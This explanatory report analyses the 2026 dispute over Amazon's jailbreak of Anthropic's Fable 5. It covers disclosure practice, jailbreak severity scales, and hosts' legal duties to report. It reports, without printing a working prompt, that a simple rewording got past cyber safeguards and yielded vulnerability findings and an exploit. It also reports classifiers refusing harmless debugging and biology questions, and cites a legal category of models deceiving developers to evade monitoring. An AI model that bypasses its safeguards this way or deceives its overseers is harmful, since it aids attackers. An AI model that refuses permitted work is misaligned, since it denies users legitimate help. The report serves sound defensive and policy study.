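Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. As before, Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic itself and applies to the specific technique that Amazon described. An attacker who found that one wording no longer worked would try another, and Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for variations.

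Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment would be the best independent evidence in the case if CAISI had published it, but the public has only Anthropic's summary, written on the day the government lifted the controls. Jacobs also reports that CAISI evaluated both sets of safeguards, but doesn't quote its conclusions.

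Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. If, for example, the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 2% of debugging requests, a team that sent 500 a day would get ten more answers a day from a weaker model. The team would probably tolerate this when fixing a broken web page, but it would be a bigger problem when fixing a security flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

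Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. After the model's return, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argued that this had happened. She was right that defenders would be worse off. Her claim that a fix was impossible looks too strong if Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, although the filter is crude because it also stops ordinary debugging.

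Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, said that security companies also lose out. Anthropic lets vetted defenders use less restricted models, but they can't build products for other people on them. In a thread quoted in thezvi's *Fable #6*, Stamos argued that security companies would turn to Chinese models instead. Some users also complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

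With the looser rules of Fable 5.1, Anthropic now permits at least part of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June.

### Why officials thought a pause was reasonable

Anthropic had argued that models like Mythos were dangerous. In April, it kept the first one from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Two months later, it sold a model of the same class to the public, arguing that the safeguards made this acceptable. Within two days, Amazon, one of its most important partners, reported a way around them that required no elaborate trick. An official who had taken Anthropic's earlier warnings seriously could reasonably expect it to stop selling the model until it understood the problem.

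A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the government wouldn't have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the sale of a consumer product ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware, he also argued that it was hard to see a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon as anything but serious.

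In response to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, one of the officials told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a threat, because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. An attacker gets Mythos if Fable 5's safeguards fail completely, but only Haiku 4.5 if that model's safeguards do. On this view, even a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards deserves more attention than a large one in a weaker model's.

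This is a good argument for a short pause to check how serious the vulnerability is, but a weaker one for keeping the model offline for 18 days, especially once the tests on other models had come back. Anthropic also had reason to worry about the precedent. All current models have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one report is enough to withdraw a model would, in its view, stop new releases across the industry. It would also let any competitor with a capable research team get a rival's model withdrawn.

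With hindsight, Anthropic would have done better to pause Fable 5 for a weekend, though on Friday afternoon it couldn't have known that the alternative was nearly three weeks offline, or been sure that a pause would be brief. The government hadn't said what would count as a fix, and it had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic could never have provided.

Politics may have made things worse. Kahn reported that Axios had quoted an unnamed source who suggested that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied that the earlier fight with the Pentagon had influenced the decision. But if the source is right, seeking an independent opinion on the jailbreak helped bring on the order, and Moussouris's politics mattered more than her reading of the evidence.

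### Which step failed?

Amazon tested the model instead of waiting for suspicious traffic on Bedrock, and found a real gap in the safeguards before anyone is known to have used it in an attack.

Notifying the developer also seems to have worked, though the evidence is thin. Amazon told Anthropic, which had the report in time to show it to an outside expert. But the finding reached a cabinet secretary within two days of the model's release, before the companies had agreed on how serious it was. If Amazon told Anthropic only hours before Jassy spoke to Bessent, Anthropic never had a proper chance to respond. Amazon could clear this up by publishing the date of its first message.

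The disagreement about severity was the first clear failure. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and thought it gave attackers nothing new, while officials believed it weakened the only barrier between the public and Mythos. They had no common scale for rating severity, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one only after the shutdown. Amazon's assessment is still unknown. Jassy's remark to Bessent about every company's models suggests he saw an industry-wide problem, but the government imposed controls on only one developer. In September, Amazon said companies should release models only when they are ready and safe, according to Reuters' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. Amazon didn't say whether Fable 5 had met that standard.

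The government's handling of the disagreement then led to a worldwide shutdown, and this was the more damaging failure. Disagreements about severity are normal in security work, and a few days of joint testing might have settled this one. The Commerce Department already had a body for such tests, CAISI. If Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion accurately, the department shut the model down over safeguards that its own experts thought well of. It is unclear whether anyone asked CAISI before Lutnick sent the letter.

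The administration hadn't settled its standards by late summer either. On 4 August, five Democratic senators pressed it to explain how it judges whether a model threatens national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026).

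## How do hosts and developers share findings and settle disputes about severity?

Software companies have received reports like Amazon's for decades, and many follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can take over one make of office router by sending it a very long password. She tells the manufacturer privately, and the two agree on a deadline, often 90 days. The manufacturer writes a patch, customers install it, and the researcher publishes the details so that other manufacturers can check for the same mistake.

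Keeping the flaw secret at first gives the manufacturer time to finish the patch before attackers learn of it. The manufacturer also has a reason to hurry, because the researcher will publish the details after 90 days whether or not the patch is ready. The two sides don't have to agree on how serious the flaw is. If the manufacturer thinks the flaw is trivial and does nothing, other experts can read the published details and decide who was right.

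Amazon and Anthropic haven't said whether they set a deadline for addressing the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon took the finding to the government within two days of the model's release, far sooner than a software company would expect a researcher to report a flaw to an outside authority.

### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can finish the repair. A patched router rejects every overlong password, but a classifier that blocks one wording of a harmful request may miss another. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, which Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Developers can still make jailbreaks rare and difficult,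 but a researcher who waited for a complete repair before publishing would never publish.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If a researcher reports it only to Anthropic and publishes it once Anthropic has fixed the fault, attackers can try it on OpenAI's and Google's models. To warn every affected company, she first has to test every model that might be vulnerable.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how much the results of such tests can vary between models. The testers ran the same attacks against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also reports tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four models, found by combining simple techniques that were already public.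 The two articles probably describe the same research, so they don't independently confirm each other.

When a jailbreak exploits a weakness that several models share, each developer has to find its own repair, and some will finish months before others. Flaws in ordinary software can also affect many companies, but sometimes a single patch works for everyone. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool called Log4j that Java applications around the world relied on, and Log4j's maintainers could write one patch for all of them.

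One advantage of closed models is that customers don't have to install anything. Once the company running a model updates its classifier, every customer on that service is protected. Anthropic can make this update itself for Claude in Foundry, but it relies on AWS to make it on Bedrock. A researcher who publishes as soon as Anthropic has fixed its own platform might therefore expose Bedrock's customers.

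### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Until recently, outsiders had few formal ways to report a jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, no technology company had an established process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That month, Anthropic began an invitation-only trial of one, covering universal jailbreaks, with HackerOne, a company that runs "bug bounties", or rewards for reporting flaws.

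Anthropic kept that focus in its later *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, where it asks for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. The program is also meant to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. Anthropic has a separate bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. In June 2026, it excluded jailbreaks from that bounty and told finders to report jailbreaks by email instead.

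A narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon found didn't fit either bounty well. That probably made little difference to Amazon, which already worked closely with Anthropic. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have had to send an email and hope someone considered it important.

After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, whether universal or not. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day, which would help if a host sent a report late on a Thursday night and officials began calling the next day. But Anthropic didn't promise to answer within a set time, and a prompt reply wouldn't have settled the disagreement in June.

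Anthropic promised the US government that it would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials and share its new safeguards so that the government could test them. It made no similar public promise to AWS, Microsoft or Google, although its confidential contracts with them may contain one.

Hosts need to know how a reported jailbreak works because they may hold the best evidence about whether anyone has used it. Suppose a stranger reports a Fable 5 jailbreak through HackerOne. AWS has up to a month of stored Fable 5 traffic and could search it for the same technique, but only if Anthropic tells AWS what to look for. If the search finds that a dozen accounts have used the jailbreak, it is much more urgent than if only the finder has.

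These channels are voluntary, and a developer can ignore or dismiss a report. A researcher who reported a router flaw can then publish it when the deadline expires, but publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers against several models at once, and there may be no patch to install. Someone who reports a jailbreak and gets no satisfactory answer therefore has more reason to go to someone with authority over the developer, such as a government. Officials then have to judge how serious the jailbreak is, perhaps within hours and without experience of similar cases.

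### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent.

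An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability measure how soon it could lead to a real attack.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences |
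| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt is enough, or the attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

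Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones, so the score is lower. Ease of weaponisation concerns the skill needed to get the model to cooperate. A jailbreak that produces expert attack code but takes weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

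Each level is several times as serious as the one below, though Anthropic doesn't give the multiple. If it were three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding the scores is reasonable on an exponential scale like this, because each extra point multiplies the risk.

But simply adding the scores would overrate some harmless jailbreaks. For example, a prompt that gets a model to repeat a textbook lesson on hacking could earn points for being public and easy to use, even though the attacker learns nothing new. Under Anthropic's rule, an assessor who finds zero capability gain stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes.

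*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's published examples from both ends of the scale. An SQL injection (a common way to attack databases) that anyone could learn from online tutorials is rated CJS-0. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

Under another rule, the assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, the developer has no quick way to fix the fault, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. For example, a jailbreak might work only once but reveal an unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use. Its low breadth would reduce the total, but the assessor could raise the level.

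It is unclear whether this discretion extends to CJS-0. Anthropic says that scoring stops when there is no capability gain, but also that the calculated level is provisional and an assessor may raise it. If an assessor can raise a CJS-0, a government worried about a jailbreak can argue for a higher rating. Otherwise, the whole rating can depend on one judgement about what counts as an existing tool.

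The discoverability axis also makes a rating unstable. A simple technique might deserve a full score because others will soon find it, but it might also deserve a zero because a trusted finder has kept it secret. If the technique then leaks to the press, the rating could go up even though neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. It scores three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into software around the world that nobody yet knew how to protect, so Anthropic rates these two cases as more severe than the third.

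The third version takes place today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, but existing tools can now do it too.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to repair first, because a developer gains little by rushing to block something that a free scanner can do. But the scale measures only how much the jailbreak adds to the danger, so a CJS-0 rating doesn't mean that Log4Shell itself is harmless. An attacker could still use the jailbroken model to take control of servers at a company that never installed the patch.

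The example is also unusually easy to score because everyone agrees that scanners can find Log4Shell today. The Fable 5 dispute was over whether other AI models, some only months old, should count as existing tools.

### Scoring Amazon's report

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with a baseline set of tools that includes other AI models. It found in its tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the capability gain is zero and Amazon's finding is rated CJS-0.

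An assessor could leave out other AI models and compare Fable 5's output only with conventional tools, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. This comparison is stricter because fewer jailbreaks would count as adding nothing to what those tools can do. It is also close to the position of the official who told Axios that the administration didn't regard weaker models as a threat.

| Axis | Anthropic's baseline | Conventional tools only |
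|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models produced the same results | Probably above zero, because the researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves and no public database listed them |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Mixed: a simple rewording got past the safeguard, but people had to turn the output into test scripts |
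| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while Amazon kept the technique secret, high once the wording was public |
| Level | CJS-0 | At least CJS-1 |

The lower limit in the last column follows from Mitchell's description of the scale, in which only a total of zero counts as informational. The actual level could be higher, but assigning one would require details that Amazon hasn't published, such as whether a scanner would have caught some of the planted flaws and how many prompts the researchers needed. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that the press reported the prompt was literally "fix this code", so the discoverability score would have risen during June.

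Most of the dispute therefore depends on whether the baseline includes other AI models. If it does, Amazon's report is information for the developer to keep on file. Otherwise, it is a security finding that needs a response, and three more scores determine how urgent it is.

Anthropic and the officials might also disagree about what to score, because Anthropic's published tests covered only the outputs in Amazon's report. If the same rewording worked on a flaw that only Mythos could find, the capability gain would be high under either baseline.

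Anthropic's baseline is better for estimating immediate danger. An attacker doesn't care whether help comes from a scanner or from Kimi K2.7, so blocking Fable 5 does little good if Kimi gives the same answer. But a weaker model that succeeds once in 50 attempts shouldn't count as a full substitute for one that succeeds every time, and Anthropic hasn't published the success rates.

Anthropic also considers what other models can do when deciding what Fable 5 should refuse. It classifies finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models can easily do it, and as high-risk otherwise. Exploit development is high-risk either way, so the one exploit in Amazon's report could be a safeguard failure and still rate only CJS-0.

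### What happens when the baseline moves?

The choice of baseline was a known problem before Fable 5 existed. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to Kumari's *Explained*. A year before the shutdown, the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry-wide approach. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) added that a capability that is advanced today might later become commonplace defensive practice.

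If the baseline moves as new models are released, a careful developer could start neglecting its safeguards without its failures being rated as serious. Suppose the developer spends heavily on safeguards and a rival releases an equally capable model with hardly any. Jailbreaking the careful developer's model would then give attackers almost nothing new, so every jailbreak of it would get a low rating. Those ratings would correctly reflect the added danger, but they would also give the developer less reason to maintain its safeguards.

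If every developer did this, each new release could lower the standard for the next. A government might therefore prefer a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a certain date. But a fixed baseline would soon produce alarming ratings for things any free model could do, and developers would block more legitimate security work to avoid those ratings.

A host sells models from several developers, so it could use the moving baseline more constructively. If a jailbreak of one model gets a low rating because another model in the same catalogue gives the answer without a jailbreak, the host has learned that the second model needs attention. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole system depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. No single developer can fix that, but a host can restrict or filter the weak model on its own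 service.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the framework in the meantime.

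The Forum uses nearly the same four measures and scores each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The Forum combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. A technique gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

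The Forum's measure of capability gain runs from zero to three. Zero means that the jailbroken model is no better than existing models or tools, including those on the black market. Three means that it performs about as well as it would without safeguards. For Fable 5, a three would therefore mean performing roughly as well as Mythos 5, the comparison that worried officials.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbreak that produces one scores zero for capability gain unless the attack is better than anything for sale.

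The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so an easy, public jailbreak can't get a high rating if it adds nothing to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic's calculated level, by contrast, is only a floor. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and the Forum says the developer should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings. If Anthropic's test results hold, Amazon's report would be handled this way, and Anthropic would still need to fix the fault.

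### How the scale compares with CVSS

Anthropic presents its scale as a counterpart to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides its measurements into four groups. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. The Threat group covers those that change over time, and the Environmental group covers those specific to one user's systems. The Supplemental group adds further information.

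NIST gave Log4Shell, for example, the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). CVSS Base metrics don't change over time, so Log4Shell is no less severe by that measure even though scanners that detect it have become widespread. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell has dropped to zero. The two ratings are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while Anthropic rates how much a model helps an attacker find it.

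Other systems leave out capability gain altogether. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 according to how widely and how well it works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of models it affects. RT is the share of harmful subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and FD is the average fidelity of the results. 0DIN's example jailbreak scores 6.95. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity.

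If the same jailbreak affected two models from one vendor, it would score 5.2. 0DIN therefore scores a jailbreak higher if it works on many companies' models, which makes sense for deciding how many developers to warn. But the formula doesn't measure whether the output would help an attacker. A jailbreak that got every model to explain school-level chemistry could score 10 if that subject counted as restricted.

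| | Anthropic's draft scale | Frontier Model Forum's framework | CVSS | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards | Jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards | Flaws in software | Jailbreaks of any kind |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Effect of better tools elsewhere | Lowers the rating | Lowers the rating | None on the Base group | Not in the formula |

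CVSS has given companies a common vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to what they should fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that also includes factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can automate the attack.

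Such questions would have helped in June. No public evidence showed that anyone was using Amazon's technique in an attack, and it required some manual work. Both facts would have counted against an immediate shutdown. But anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and the technique was easy to repeat. The answers would have supported urgent joint testing over doing nothing or taking the model offline worldwide.

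Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a software flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that the system can cover the same risk as CVSS-based methods with about an eighth of the repair work. Nobody has built an equivalent for jailbreaks. Hosts could supply some of the data for one by counting how often a known technique appears in the traffic they store.

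The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the customer's setup. A jailbroken chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries can embarrass a shop, while a jailbroken agent with access to the shop's servers can destroy its records. Anthropic's draft rates both the same if the technique is the same. A developer usually doesn't know what a Bedrock customer has connected to the model. The customer knows, and AWS may know part of it, so they would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber warns that most organisations never made such adjustments to their CVSS scores.

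### Can a developer fairly rate its own fault?

A developer that rates a jailbreak of its own model has a conflict of interest, because a high rating could force it to stop selling the model. Resilient Cyber objects that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust. Techzine complains more broadly that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for the whole industry, although it agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most.

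Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four companies would benefit from a scale on which most jailbreaks look minor. The other three compete with Anthropic and would notice a rule that favoured Claude, but they also sell Claude, and the scale would apply to their own models too. Moving the work to the Frontier Model Forum adds OpenAI to the group but doesn't add anyone who doesn't sell models.

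The floor rule offers some protection, because a company can't calculate a CJS-3 and then lower it to CJS-1. However, an assessor who wants a low level can choose low scores at the start. Capability gain is the most tempting score to understate, since a zero there makes the other three irrelevant.

Outsiders who have the prompts, the code and access to the weaker models can check a claim of zero capability gain by testing whether those models produce the same results. The developer's rating would then be, at worst, a first estimate. Software companies sometimes rate their own flaws too, as Resilient Cyber acknowledges. But Amazon's report is still unpublished, so independent researchers can't repeat Anthropic's tests exactly. Giving the material to a few trusted laboratories would solve this without handing it to attackers.

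Resilient Cyber would like an established security organisation to run the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8. One of that project's founding members wrote the article, and so has a stake in the recommendation. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST and the National Security Agency, so the companies would still have influence but wouldn't decide alone.

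Companies also need to agree on how to respond to each severity rating. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It hasn't published deadlines for the lower levels or said at which level it would take a model offline. The draft also has no procedure for cases where the host and developer calculate different levels.

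## When do hosts report to governments, and what can governments do?

Cloud hosts don't have to tell governments most of what they learn about AI safety. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, and allows them to hand over customers' messages in an emergency. California, New York and the European Union require the company that trained a model to report serious AI incidents, so AWS has no such duty for Claude. None of these laws required Amazon to tell officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak or prohibited it from doing so.

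SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, and the RAISE Act is New York's equivalent. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a non-profit that Congress set up to receive tips and pass them to the police.

| Route | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover a host that didn't train the model? |
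|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child-protection law (mandatory) | Online service providers | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC | Yes |
| US Stored Communications Act (optional) | Companies that offer communication, storage or processing to the public | Good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure | None | A government body | Generally yes |
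| SB 53 (mandatory) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No, though it may report as a member of the public |
| RAISE Act (mandatory from 1 January 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | No, though it may report as a member of the public |
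| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (mandatory) | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mandatory from December 2027 or August 2028) | Distributors of those systems | The system presents a risk | Immediately | The provider or importer, and national authorities | Only if the host distributes a complete high-risk system |
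| Informal contact | Anyone | The company's own judgement | None | Any official it chooses | Yes |

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* places the duty on the company that provides the online service, regardless of who trained the model. According to the Code's amendment notes, the section referred to "remote computing service providers" until 2018, when Congress shortened this to "providers". In federal law, a remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network, which describes Bedrock well.

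The provider has to report only what it actually knows about, and it doesn't have to monitor customers or scan their files. A host that checked nothing would therefore rarely have anything to report, but AWS does check images on Bedrock. Its terms allow it to store and review a flagged image only to decide whether it is abuse material, and it "may" then report to NCMEC or another authority. The word "may" makes sense while AWS is unsure what the image shows, but once a reviewer has recognised an apparent offence, the law requires AWS to report it.

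A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The maximums are lower for providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users. A provider may also report an offence that someone seems to be planning, but it doesn't have to. After filing a report, it must preserve the contents for a year, whereas AWS normally keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

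The law lists useful details for a provider's report, such as the suspect's internet address and the time of the upload, but leaves their inclusion to the provider's "sole discretion". A provider can therefore comply fully with the law and still send a report that the police cannot use.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, according to *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026). Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of them, about 73%, and these contained "no actionable information".

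None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, though the number made it look as if people were using AI to make enormous quantities of abuse images. Amazon had scanned data gathered to train its own models and compared it with a database of known abuse images of real victims, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). It removed the matches before training. Before this explanation came out, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, had puzzled over the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year.

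Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, said Amazon had given almost no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. NCMEC couldn't trace the material or get it taken down. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and didn't have those details. It also said it deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so NCMEC had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

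Other companies sent better reports. McNulty said theirs came in very small numbers and included details that NCMEC could pass to the police. The numbers were small only in comparison with Amazon's. According to NCMEC's later figures, companies other than Amazon sent more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data.

These reports are weak evidence of the quality of Amazon's reports from Bedrock. When a Bedrock customer uploads an abuse image, AWS should know at least the account, the time and the internet address. If the customer is a company with its own users, AWS may be able to identify the company but not the person who uploaded the image. McNulty said AWS filed far fewer reports than Amazon's AI operations, but Amazon declined to break the figures down by business, so the number from Bedrock is unknown.

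The law's incentives help explain the large number of reports. Amazon risked a fine for knowingly leaving out a real case, but no penalty for sending a report that nobody could investigate. A law on AI incidents with the same incentives could lead hosts to send a small state office more classifier flags than it could review.

### Handing over messages in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that carry, store or process the public's messages from disclosing the contents. One exception allows disclosure to a government body if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure without delay.

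Suppose an AWS reviewer reads flagged Fable 5 traffic and finds a customer planning to poison a school's water supply the next morning. The Act would let AWS send the conversation to the police without waiting for a warrant, but wouldn't require it to. If the plan were instead to empty strangers' bank accounts, this exception wouldn't apply, because the danger is financial. AWS could then share the conversation only under another exception, such as the one for protecting its own rights or property, or in response to a legal demand.

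It is less certain how far the Act protects prompts that a customer has agreed to let the host review, because its protection for processing services depends partly on whether the company is authorised to read the contents for purposes other than processing. The question rarely arises for models whose traffic AWS can't read and doesn't keep, because AWS has nothing to disclose.

Amazon's June report raised no such problem. Its researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the report contained no customer's messages.

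### State incident laws and the host

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold (Counsel Stack; California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A host that only runs such a model isn't covered. If Amazon trains its own model above the threshold, it has to report incidents involving that model, but not incidents involving Claude.

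The definition is less clear for a host that retrains another company's model, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's R1. The computing total includes the original training run and any later changes by the developer. A host that made small changes to a very large open-weight model might therefore count as having trained a frontier model, though the definition doesn't specify how much retraining is enough.

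Critical safety incidents are rare by design. The definition covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- developers or users lose control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

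A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The Fable 5 jailbreak caused no known harm and the model didn't deceive anyone, so even Anthropic wouldn't have had to report it.

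California's SB 53 doesn't count the risk from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". In the dispute about how to rate jailbreaks, Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker AI models would therefore not count under this exclusion unless a textbook, a website or an ordinary scanning tool also offered the information.

New York uses nearly the same definitions as California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

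One clause of the New York law could also apply to hosts. It allows penalties if "any person" deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which large developers have to file with the state. AWS operates Claude, but the safer reading is that only Anthropic would have to pay if it forgot to file, because the duty to file belongs to the developer and the daily $1,000 penalty is for an entity that fails to file "as required". The clause is about registration and adds no duty to report incidents.

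### When the host knows first

A host can still affect when a developer's deadline begins because, according to the statute's text as published by Counsel Stack, California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. A California State Assembly legislative analysis counts them from the incident itself, but the statute is binding.

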